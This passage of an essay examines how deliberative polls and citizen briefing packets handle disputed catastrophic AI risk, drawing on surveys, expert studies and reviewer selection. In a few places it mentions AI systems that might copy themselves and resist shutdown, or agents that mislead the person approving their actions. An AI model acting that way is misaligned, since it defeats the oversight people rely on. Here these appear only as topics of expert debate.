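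Even if it was an oversight, it could have affected the other answers. Respondents read that AI might become uncontrollable, and soon afterwards rated arguments about software that decides who gets a loan. In the first argument for testing, supporters warned that AI could harm millions of people, "even in ways we can't yet anticipate". But the proposed tests covered legal compliance, professional standards, security and bias, not whether operators could shut a system down. Respondents frightened by the earlier passage could do little about it except support the tests.

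A sceptical reviewer could object that the drafters raised an alarm and let it influence questions about something else, and a worried one that they raised the danger, reported that other experts thought it exaggerated, and never mentioned it again. A reviewer who looks at each section separately could easily miss either problem, so somebody needs to read the whole questionnaire from the beginning, as a respondent would.

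### Why one side's arguments did better

Respondents in both surveys rated five pairs of arguments for and against mandatory testing. In 2025, each argument in favour convinced between 77% and 84% of respondents, and each argument against convinced between 59% and 69%. The two figures in every pair add up to at least 141%, so at least 41% of respondents must have found both arguments convincing.

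The gap doesn't prove that the drafters slanted the text, though an opponent of testing might take it that way. The same gap would appear if testing were a good idea and the drafters had presented both sides as well as anyone could. It could also appear if most respondents already distrusted AI companies. The ratings measure how well an argument persuades these readers, so a weak argument can get the same score as a strong one that is badly written.

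Reading the arguments helps a little. Supporters of testing described a program that wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud, some of whom later lost their homes. Opponents replied that any new technology will have "some hiccups", but gave no example of harm from testing, such as a useful medical program that reached patients too late because of it. A reviewer who opposes testing could say the drafters should have found one. The drafters might answer that few existed, because the government had not yet required the tests. Settling that would take knowledge of the subject, which the percentages don't provide.

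The 2024 results also help because the researchers used the same ten arguments, word for word, in both years. The table gives the percentage of respondents who found each argument convincing.

| Argument for testing | 2024 | 2025 | Argument against testing | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government should prevent harm, as with new drugs | 86 | 83 | Government should wait for clear evidence of a problem | 51 | 60 |
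| Companies cut corners on safety | 84 | 84 | Industry can test faster than government | 59 | 64 |
| Errors have already done serious harm | 87 | 84 | Existing laws already make companies liable | 56 | 62 |
| Companies use AI to harm customers for profit | 87 | 82 | Companies that harm customers will lose them | 49 | 59 |
| Many AI programs are biased | 81 | 77 | Officials would insert their own bias | 66 | 69 |

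The average gap between the two sides fell from about 28 points in 2024 to 19 in 2025. The wording stayed the same, so the size of the gap must depend partly on who reads the text and when. The 2024 respondents were registered voters, the 2025 respondents were adults in general, and the two samples came from different online panels. Opinion may also have shifted between the surveys. Support for mandatory testing fell only from 81% to 79%, although respondents in 2025 found every argument against it more convincing.

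### Deliberative polls on AI

Stanford researchers have run deliberative polls on narrower questions about AI. In October 2025, for *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab asked 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to consider the proposals in a Colorado law on AI. It compared their answers with those of control groups of 273 and 67 people. Participants discussed how AI is used in jobs, medical care and housing, what rights consumers should have, and what the law should require of the companies that build or use these systems.

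The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) deals with predictive AI, which makes or informs decisions about people, for instance by ranking job applicants, but not with generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. The first term it defines is "algorithmic discrimination". Experts who fear losing control of AI are mostly thinking of successors to generative systems such as ChatGPT, so the organisers' choice of this law determined what participants would and would not discuss about catastrophe.

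This was a reasonable choice for a poll on one law. Participants had specific provisions to consider, and drafters could explain them without deciding whether AI might kill everybody. People argue about how to prevent a biased program from rejecting tenants, but hardly anyone doubts that a program can be biased, so the dispute is largely about remedies, which the method handles well. However, the title describes a deliberation on "AI policies", and a reader who sees only the title might assume that participants had considered the whole subject.

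Briefing material limited to one law can go out of date even on the topics it covers. Colorado's legislators have since narrowed the law after a federal lawsuit and a stay of enforcement, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Some of the provisions participants considered are now out of date, though their opinions on discrimination may still be useful to the legislators.

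Public forums on generative AI do not necessarily cover catastrophic risk. Meta and Stanford have held forums on generative AI, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* gives the questions for one of them. Participants considered how AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, should provide "proactive, personalized experiences" and how agents and users should interact. An industry-wide forum in November 2025 also discussed AI agents, and Stanford reports that it had 503 participants from the United States and India.

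Some worried researchers expect trouble from AI agents in particular, because an agent can act without a person approving each step. But asking how an agent should treat its user assumes that developers can make it behave as the public prefers. A company designing a product has good reason to ask this, but a participant could answer every question about personalisation without considering whether developers can keep control of much more capable agents.

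### The People's Panel on AI

The People's Panel on AI had a much wider remit. Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data, organised it in 2023 during the week of the UK government's AI Safety Summit. The group's *People's Panel on AI* (2023) sets out a plan for 12 randomly selected members of the public to attend the AI Fringe, a series of events held alongside the summit. They would then give their verdict on AI and make recommendations to government, industry and others. Eleven people took part.

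Members of the People's Panel on AI learned mostly from events and conversations. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Perspectives from the AI Fringe 2023* (2023), they spent four days attending selected sessions, talking to experts, trying out generative AI and deliberating with a facilitator. They also listened to sessions on the future of work and watched a recording of the summit's closing plenary, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023). On a panel like this, the organisers determine much of what members learn by choosing the sessions, as drafters do by writing a briefing packet. An advisory committee that reviewed only written material would miss those choices.

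*People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) lists the panel's seven recommendations. Members wanted a global governing body for AI, a central role for citizens in British AI policy, public education, help for workers, a continuing national conversation, a focus on human needs, and transparency from everyone involved. They did not mention extinction or loss of control. A global body could deal with both, but members described it in terms of who should belong to it and which countries it should include.

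Members gave catastrophe some attention. On the last day they reviewed what they had heard at the Fringe and the summit. They were glad that governments had acknowledged the importance of AI safety and compared it with safety in aviation and nuclear power. They had wanted to hear more about "practical safety systems to address AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction", so at least some members saw a danger of mass killing through misuse and thought they had been told too little about preventing it. They also wanted more about climate change, the power of technologists and the harm that social media already does.

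It is unclear why this did not become a recommendation. The eleven members had only four days, and they may have cared more about jobs and schools, which they knew from experience, or heard too little about catastrophe to recommend anything about it. The facilitator reported that members had moved "beyond the hype" to look at everyday uses of AI, and that several left with fewer fears. By saying "hype", the facilitator assumed those fears were unfounded, in which case the panel had taught its members something. But if some of the fears were justified, the choice of sessions may have reassured people who should have stayed worried.

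Connected by Data edited the panel's chapter in the Royal Academy of Engineering's collection, and took a position there too. The chapter argues that governments should judge their AI policy by whether AI is delivering public good according to the public's priorities, not by asking "Did we prevent the worst harms?" Someone who thought there was a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe would find that ranking odd, because failing to prevent the worst harms might leave no one alive to benefit.

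### Leaving the dispute out

In these cases, organisers often avoided the dispute about the risk by limiting their scope. The Colorado poll was about decision-making software, and participants in Meta's forum discussed how agents should treat their users. In 2025 the Maryland researchers described the dispute and then asked about other things. They had gone furthest in 2024, when they briefed respondents on uncontrollable AI and asked about a treaty to control it, but they did not ask whether respondents believed in the danger.

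That need not mean anyone avoided the subject on purpose. Legislators want opinions on bills and companies want opinions on products, and both give drafters definite proposals to explain. The People's Panel doesn't fit the pattern well. Its remit was broad enough to include catastrophe, but its members made no recommendation about it.

Some people would deliberately leave catastrophe out of public discussion. In another chapter of the Royal Academy of Engineering's collection, contributors from industry write that existential risks matter but "fall outside the general public's sphere of influence". They want the government to prepare for those risks but to focus public discussion on how AI affects people now. They have a point about the value of experience, since anyone who has applied for a loan or a job can say something useful about software used to judge applicants.

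But organisers hold deliberations partly to give people influence they otherwise lack, so a lack of influence is a weak reason to leave a subject out. The same contributors want the government to present AI as "an evolutionary tool rather than a revolutionary force". A sceptic would gladly accept that description in a briefing packet as neutral background, but anyone who expects AI to escape human control would say the government had already taken the other side.

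## Why a dispute about the risk itself is harder to balance than a dispute about policy

The America in One Room layout gives background first, then arguments for and against each proposal. It works as long as all sides accept the background. Suppose a river floods a town every few winters, and the council asks a citizens' assembly whether to build a wall, move the nearest houses or subsidise insurance. Engineers may disagree bitterly about the wall, but they all expect more floods, so the drafters can describe the floods in the opening chapter without objection from the advisory committee.

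Participants need that chapter to weigh the arguments. Supporters of the wall compare a town that has one with a town that doesn't, and the background describes what would happen in the second town. Opponents rely on the same description but draw different conclusions from it.

Now suppose half the engineers think a new dam upstream has ended the floods. They object less to the wall's appearance or cost than to the opening chapter, where the drafters have stated the other side's main claim, that the river will still flood, as fact. The drafters could delete the claim, but then participants wouldn't know why anyone wants a wall. They could move it to the wall's "for" column, but the arguments for moving houses and subsidising insurance also depend on it. Participants would have to decide whether the river will flood before they could use the rest of the table.

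The opening chapter of a packet on catastrophic AI risk describes the danger. The drafters need a description that all sides accept, and experts are the obvious people to ask.

### What 272 experts said about the danger

In autumn 2025, researchers asked 272 experts on AI risk from 37 countries how much harm AI might do over the next five years (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

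The experts considered 24 risks, from biased decisions to new weapons. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Because experts skipped the risks they didn't know about, the number of answers per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

Saeri and colleagues report that the average probability of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming that governments and companies took no extra precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons design or copying itself. The figure for misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, was about 17%.

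Saying that experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10% could mislead readers unless the briefing also explains how broadly the researchers defined "catastrophic". An outcome counted if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something intangible, such as democracy. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. An expert who thought runaway AI was absurd but expected cybercrime to cost more than $100 billion could have given a high figure. Forecasting tournaments with a stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, have produced estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

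The percentages are also averages. If half the experts had answered 1% and the other half 33%, the average would be 17%, which none of them believed. Saeri and colleagues don't report a split that neat, but they write that experts "diverge sharply" on the probability of catastrophe. Experts disagreed more about misalignment and dangerous capabilities than about cybercrime, because the first two have no record of past cases to start from. They still disagreed after three rounds of reading each other's reasons.

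The choice of experts matters too. The researchers invited 826 people from their own database or on other experts' recommendations, and 163 of them took part. The other participants apparently came through professional networks or nominated themselves on a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. A sceptical reviewer would emphasise this, and a worried one could reply that the people who study a danger are the right people to ask about it.

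A footnote in the paper makes clear that the numbers summarise what experts believe. On the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a heading for the same finding states that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" a probability of at least 10%, and the words "experts judged" appear only in the sentence below it. A drafter could easily copy the heading and present the average opinion of a divided panel as a fact about AI.

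### What the two sides disagree about

An earlier and much smaller study tried to find out why people disagree about the danger from AI. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of the danger and 11 who were worried about it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls this an adversarial collaboration, because opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds.

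Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The study team found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the work. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants read, argued on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view.

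The sceptics and the worried participants hardly converged on the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the worried participants. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously, not because a sceptic had persuaded them.

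A gap that size changes the estimated benefit of every proposal in a table. If a treaty halved the risk, the median worried participant would expect it to remove ten percentage points of risk and the median sceptic 0.06, so the worried participant would see about 170 times as much benefit. The sceptics still cared about the risk, and one of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

Part of the disagreement was about how a catastrophe would happen. Sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, and that killing everyone is hard even for something that can kill a great many people. They also expected people to notice the danger and respond. Worried participants thought many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. They saw alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as a hard problem that nobody yet knew how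 to solve, and they thought competition gave companies a reason not to wait for a solution.

The two groups disagreed even more about timing. Both put the chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all economically relevant work by 2100 at about 90%. But Rosenberg and colleagues found that the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance and the worried group a 40% chance of some very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. A packet about the next few decades would therefore show a much larger disagreement between these groups than a packet about the next millennium.

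They also disagreed about what counts as evidence. The worried group gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see an AI system do something dangerous. The two groups agreed that one useful test was whether an evaluator such as METR, which checks AI systems for dangerous abilities, would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics more, and its absence would reassure the worried group. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

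This is partly a matter of arithmetic. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't also think there is a one-in-five chance that new evidence will soon raise their estimate to 1%, because that possibility alone would make their current estimate at least 0.2%. A consistent sceptic therefore has to expect to remain sceptical, and organisers who hope that a few more years of research will settle what the background chapter should say may have to wait much longer.

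Policymakers have the same difficulty with evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research for *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries. They found robust evidence for some risks, such as AI-generated scams and fake images. For risks from future systems, researchers have to rely on theory, modelling and laboratory studies. They write that the "likelihood, nature, and timing" of a loss of control remain uncertain. According to a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, they also caution that experts' views on the likelihood vary widely.

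Drafters should keep both the statement about uncertainty and the statement about disagreement, because they describe different things. In the 2023 study, one sceptic ended with an estimate of 0.0001% and one worried participant with 55%. "The likelihood is uncertain" describes neither view well, and someone who read only that sentence might think the experts were all unsure.

The dispute over who bears the burden of proof is the hardest of these to present in a packet, because people rarely mention it. A prosecutor has to prove that the defendant is guilty, while a drug company has to show that its product is safe. It is accurate to say that nobody has shown that advanced AI will escape human control, and also that nobody has shown that it will stay under human control. A drafter who prints only one of these statements has assigned the burden of proof to one side.

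In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one reader argued that the burden of proof falls on the worried side, because they predict a break with everything that has happened so far. Another agreed, and added that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. The worried group cited its own precedent, that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often been fatal to less intelligent ones. Bengio and colleagues don't assign the burden to anyone, and instead describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed.

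### Where drafters take a side before the arguments begin

Drafters can take a side in these disputes without meaning to, in parts of the packet that reviewers may not think of as arguments, such as the title. "How should we prevent an AI catastrophe?" implies that there is something to prevent, while "How can the country make the most of AI?" suggests that there isn't. Organisers who convened an assembly on "high-risk AI", as Zhang proposes for the United States, would be suggesting to members that some AI is dangerous before they opened the packet. A more neutral title could ask what, if anything, the government should do about claims that AI might cause a catastrophe. A determined sceptic would still object that, since nobody convenes an assembly on alien invasion, convening one on AI implies that the risk is credible.

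The order of topics also matters. If catastrophe comes after ten pages on fake videos and biased hiring software, it can look like an afterthought. If it comes first, participants may read about the hiring software with extinction on their minds. Omissions have a similar effect. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage from the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems. They explain this choice and mention that a United Nations panel will consider the wider effects. But a citizen who received only the 2026 edition might conclude that AI experts worry mostly about weapons, hackers and losing control.

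Drafters can also take the danger for granted when they list policy options, much as the climate booklet's drafters took the net-zero target for granted in all four pathways. If the options are a treaty, a licensing system and a pause, it helps to add "no special measures", provided the drafters present it as a policy that sensible people defend and not as what happens if everyone else fails to agree. Some sceptics may still not choose it. One sceptic in the 2023 study saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity than to a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

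The future without action could be taken for granted in the flood packet, but it is especially hard to describe for AI. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about two futures, one with no additional precautions and one in which governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. The experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was 21.5% in the first future and 12% in the second. For misalignment, it was about 17% and 9%. Saeri and colleagues did not specify the efforts, so the experts may have had quite different ones in mind. The estimates for the first future are nearly twice those for the second, so a drafter who quotes one without saying which future it describes could mislead readers about the size of the danger.

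Sceptics expect people to take precautions as dangers appear, so they would object that a background chapter describing a future without any was unrealistic. Many worried experts think competition will stop companies from taking precautions unless governments force them to, so they would object just as strongly to a chapter that assumed companies would act sensibly by themselves.

Single words can do as much damage. The Maryland drafters, for example, described harms as "hypothetical" but not benefits. The effect of "extinction" is less obvious. In the 2023 study, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.12%, but the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity at 1%, roughly eight times as high. The worried group's figures were 20% and 32%. If a packet mentions only extinction, participants will think the sceptics are more dismissive than they are. If it uses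 "catastrophe" in the broad sense of the Delphi study, participants may think that nearly everyone agrees.

### False balance and false consensus

Giving each side half a page on the danger and leaving participants to judge can mislead them about how experts are divided, as newspaper coverage of climate change did. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. In just over half, reporters gave roughly equal attention to the view that people contribute to global warming and the view that natural changes alone explain it. Climate scientists overwhelmingly held the first view by then, but a reader who trusted the newspapers would have thought the scientists were evenly divided.

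This is false balance, which makes a weak minority view look as strong as the majority's. The opposite error is false consensus, in which drafters present the majority's view as what "experts" think and leave out a minority's serious arguments. Most geologists rejected continental drift until the 1960s. A packet from 1950 that omitted it would have accurately reflected the profession's opinion, but participants would not have learned about a theory that turned out to be right.

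Giving a minority view less space reduces the risk of false balance but raises the risk of false consensus, so drafters need to know which error they are closer to making. For climate change, they could find out by counting how many climate scientists held each view, because almost everyone accepted that climate scientists were the right people to count.

Whether a view on catastrophic AI risk looks isolated depends on which experts are counted. In the 2023 study, someone who thought an existential catastrophe was likely would have been very isolated among the superforecasters, as would someone who thought it almost impossible among the AI safety researchers. Each side can therefore complain that giving the other equal space is false balance.

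AI safety researchers have spent the most time on whether AI poses a catastrophic risk, but people who think a danger is unreal seldom make a career of studying it. The same is true of UFO investigators, who know the most about sightings and are presumably also more inclined to believe in them, and of volcanologists, who are widely trusted about volcanoes. Nobody can tell which group AI safety researchers resemble without already knowing whether the danger is real.

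Surveying AI experts more generally does not avoid this problem. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, who fell into two groups, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. The least worried were also the least familiar with the concepts that safety researchers use. They might worry more if they read more, but they could equally have looked at the subject, found it unconvincing and stopped reading. In the same survey, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This does not show a consensus on how likely a catastrophe is, because people can agree with that statement and still think one very unlikely.

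Track records are a limited test of whose forecasts to trust. Superforecasters have good ones, but mostly on questions about the next two years, and their advantage has not shown up on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the forecasts that superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022 on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The two groups did equally well overall, and both underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

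This result should make readers a little less confident in anyone who thinks powerful AI is far away. It is less informative about whether such AI would be dangerous, the question that most divided the two groups. Employees of AI companies know about systems that outsiders have not seen, but their employers have a great deal of money at stake. Drafters can defend counting any of these groups as the experts, and their choice will largely determine which error they seem to be making.

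### What opponents can still agree to print

Opposing reviewers may still be able to approve a text. They don't have to agree about AI to agree on a description of their disagreement, and the 2023 study gives some reason for optimism about that. At the end of the study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics' summary of the worried case resembled what the worried participants wrote themselves, and the reverse was also true. The participants never wrote a joint text, but the researchers' lists are close to a two-column page for a briefing packet.

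Adversarial collaborations often don't change participants' opinions much. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in one said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had, and 41% gave more complicated answers. An advisory committee can still do its job without changing anyone's mind.

Reviewers can also agree on conditional claims. Someone who doubts that an AI system will ever be able to copy itself to other computers and resist being shut down may readily accept that such a system would be hard to control. A packet could then present the dispute as being about whether and how soon anyone will build one. The claim needs careful wording, because two reviewers might approve it with different systems in mind. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that when participants considered an AI that resists shutdown, the worried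 ones imagined it defying governments, while the sceptics imagined something much more innocuous that technically met the definition.

Finally, stakeholders can agree on why they disagree. Bengio and colleagues explain the disagreement about jobs well. Some economists expect AI to have modest effects on employment and others expect it to reduce wages and employment severely, partly because they make different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear. Economists from either camp could endorse that explanation. For catastrophic risk, Rosenberg and colleagues identify four such differences: how long it will take for AI to far surpass humans, how often AI systems will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Participants would learn more from those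 four questions than from two percentage estimates of the risk.

The lists also show why each side has to check its own case. A reader on the forum noticed that the sceptics' version of the worried group's list omitted its first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics had instead emphasised an argument for caution about unlikely disasters, which the worried participants used much less. That argument makes the worried side seem to accept that disaster is unlikely. A drafter who relied on well-meaning sceptics for the worried case would have printed a slightly weaker version, and only a worried reviewer would have been likely to notice. There was also some distrust on both sides. Only seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 worried participants said they were satisfied with the other group, and some complained that their opponents had misunderstood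 them.

These participants were also an unusual selection. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited sceptics who put the risk of extinction below 1% and worried people whom they expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%, and they looked for people who would collaborate. This favoured people with views towards either end of the range, although the lowest starting estimate in the worried group was 4%. The study had no group of critics who think talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, though these critics would certainly expect the briefing materials to include their view. People who would welcome a future run by machines might expect the same.

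Attribution doesn't solve this problem. "Some researchers believe AI will kill everyone within five years" and "Some researchers believe AI can never be dangerous" might both be true, and reviewers could quickly confirm each, but the drafters would still have to decide whether either belongs in the packet. They would also have to decide whether a view held by a dozen researchers should go in the summary, the table or a footnote. The advisory committee can vote on these questions, but the result will depend on whom the organiser has appointed.

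## Choosing the reviewers

To appoint reviewers with opposing views, an organiser must first identify those views. Often they are already well established. Republicans and Democrats had long-standing positions on immigration before policy experts from both parties vetted the 2019 America in One Room booklet, as Participedia describes. In 2017 a Korean deliberative poll, which *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) later used as a test case for AI-simulated citizens, asked whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors. Each answer is backed by organisations with spokespeople and years of published arguments.

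### The Korean electricity committee

Even when opposing camps are well organised, they can disagree over how many seats each should get. In 2026 the Korean government was drawing up an electricity plan for the years to 2040 with help from 79 outside experts. Like the organisers of a briefing packet, it had to choose people who disagree. Asia Business Daily's *Electricity Plan Experts '6 From Civic Groups vs 1 From Nuclear'* reports that six experts came from civic groups and only one from the nuclear sector. The president of the Korean Nuclear Society asked for more nuclear experts, and a lawmaker from the People Power Party compared the committee to a tilted playing field.

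The six-to-one ratio is based on employers, and the balance depends on the question. All five civic groups want much more renewable power. Together with one member from a wind company and one from a solar company, they hold eight seats. On whether to build more reactors, the newspaper identifies only three of the civic groups as opponents, and those three hold four seats. Another four experts represent gas, hydrogen, coal and thermal power.

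That leaves 66 people whom the newspaper doesn't place on either side. If most of them are engineers who like nuclear power, the nuclear sector has little reason to complain. Outsiders can't easily check, because the ministry keeps the list private, saying it might cause controversy.

### Five groups with a claim to a seat

Experts on AI disagree about several things at once, and at least five groups could reasonably ask for a seat on an advisory committee.

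Some researchers fear that people will lose control of AI. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that shares this fear, warns in *Keep The Future Human* (2026) of a "race to replace" people in most jobs and decisions, with ever more power going to unaccountable institutions and their machines. Other scientists doubt that people will lose control, and in the 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, one of the two groups saw AI as a tool that people can control.

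A third group wants to deal first with AI's current harms, among which Austin lists mental health effects, cyberattacks and risks to children. The fourth group is developers who warn of the danger while building the systems. Austin notes that the companies themselves see some chance that accelerated development will lead to serious harm or even human extinction. The fifth group wants AI to develop faster. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (October 2026) reported that founders and investors in San Francisco were delighted with the White House's hands-off approach.

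The positions and membership of these groups are much less clear than those of political parties. Landemore and Tang write that when Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in September, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier". A few weeks later, Austin quotes him as saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. The two statements are compatible, but a single reviewer for "the developers" would have to decide which one to emphasise. The company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* could be grouped with either the developers or the worried researchers.

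Some groups are also much easier to find than others. AI companies have policy staff who answer invitations, and researchers worried about AI risk have institutes and campaigns. Similarly, the Korean nuclear sector has a society whose president can demand more seats. Scientists who think an AI catastrophe is far-fetched mostly work on something else, so an organiser would have to search for them.

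### Balanced on regulation, lopsided on catastrophe

Suppose an organiser appoints six people to review a packet on AI, and they are evenly split on regulation. A civil rights lawyer, a trade union official and the head of a children's charity want strict new rules. A start-up founder, a free-market economist and a lobbyist for software companies oppose such rules.

But the lawyer is worried about biased hiring software, the union official about jobs and the charity about chatbots. All six think runaway AI is unrealistic. If the drafters wrote that experts consider loss of control a remote possibility, nobody on the committee would object, and the organiser could truthfully say that people on both sides of the AI debate had approved the text.

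The organiser could replace the lawyer with a researcher who fears losing control of AI and wants strict rules. That would keep the split on regulation and give the worried side one reviewer against five. It might also suggest that only people who like regulation fear a catastrophe. Someone could easily fear a catastrophe and still oppose national rules, because they expect such rules to put a less careful country in the lead.

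The committee needs informed people on both sides of each dispute that the packet covers, preferably more than one on each side. It doesn't need every combination of views, and a committee of twelve couldn't include them all once there were four yes-or-no questions, which produce sixteen combinations. The organiser should list the disputes before inviting anyone, with "Is there a serious risk of catastrophe?" listed separately from "Should the government regulate AI?"

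### Stanford's Industry-Wide Forum

The Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025 is a good test of how much outsiders can learn about a real committee. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran it online as a deliberative poll on AI agents, with 503 participants from the United States and India. The lab first announced it with Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal. DoorDash and Microsoft joined later, according to the lab's *DoorDash and Microsoft join Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum on Future of AI Agents*.

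Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about using them in medicine and finance. They were more open to those uses if the agent had to protect privacy or get the user's approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that they also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They preferred agents to ask about their culture rather than guess it from their location or language.

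The reviewers included the Collective Intelligence Project, which consults the public about AI, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group. Academics from Ashoka University and the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, both in India, were also reviewers. *People Shaping AI*, by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that these reviewers checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy, and that some also answered participants' questions as panellists.

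The lab names organisations and universities there but no individuals, so readers can't tell whether any reviewer had worked on catastrophic risk. At the time, the two organisations were mostly presenting work on other subjects. *Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of its 2025 consultations with more than 10,000 people, lists fairness and misinformation as the main worries. The Hoover Institution reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology presented research on students' use of AI at a symposium that December. Either organisation may still have provided a reviewer who specialises in catastrophic risk.

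A reviewer who fears losing control of AI would have had something to add even to a poll on everyday agents, in which participants became more supportive of riskier uses when users could approve the final step. That reviewer might have asked the drafters to explain that a more capable agent could mislead the person approving its actions. A sceptic might have replied that this has little to do with booking flights. With both reviewers on the committee, participants might have read a sentence or two about how far they could rely on the approval step.

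The companies had a large part in choosing the subject. In its first announcement, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab promised feedback on questions "the AI industry is considering" and told companies that the forum would improve "product market fit" (how well a product suits its customers). Meta gives two guiding questions, on how AI agents should be used and where users see the most value in them. Neither Meta nor the lab says in these announcements who wrote the individual survey questions.

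They also don't explain who paid. Meta lists the forum among its own Community Forums, a series of deliberations in which it says "we invest". The Behavioural Insights Team, which ran the October 2023 Community Forum, describes that one as "sponsored by Meta". The six companies plausibly paid for the industry-wide version too, but participants should not have to guess.

The organiser also had interests. Stanford University says that fees from the trademark on deliberative polling support research at its Center for Deliberative Democracy. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, also co-authored a framework for AI agents. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) presents the forum as one of three projects supporting that framework. Siu and her co-authors want agents to move in stages towards full autonomy under human governance, with evidence of safety required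 at each stage. They hope the deliberations will help society towards collaboration with AI "rather than resistance or fear".

Another of the three projects is an industry consortium whose core members include Stanford, Anthropic and all six forum companies. In July 2026 the lab invited industry leaders to a symposium, *Understanding AI Adoption*, on the obstacles people face in adopting AI. Many researchers would share these aims, and an organiser who holds them can still run a fair poll. But someone who thinks people are right to be afraid would see resistance as sensible and staying away from AI as a choice. An advisory committee needs at least one reviewer who would notice when that choice is treated as an obstacle.

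Little is public about the next round. When Siu announced the results, he promised a forum later in 2026 with more companies and a broader scope, but did not name the companies or the reviewers. Meta's list of forums, updated in June 2026, ends with those of November 2025, and the lab's page for the July symposium lists only the 2025 industry-wide forum.

### Should the companies be involved?

Companies have commissioned many of these exercises. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines ones by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The main argument for involving companies is that they decide how their products behave, so they can act on what participants tell them. Meta says its forum on the metaverse, its shared virtual worlds, contributed directly to one new tool for moderating speech there.

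Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* argues that competition and profit may lead companies to overlook ordinary people's concerns, which is a reason to put those concerns in front of them. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* adds that deliberative forums can greatly increase the scale of public input. Companies also know things about their systems that outside drafters don't, and can correct mistakes.

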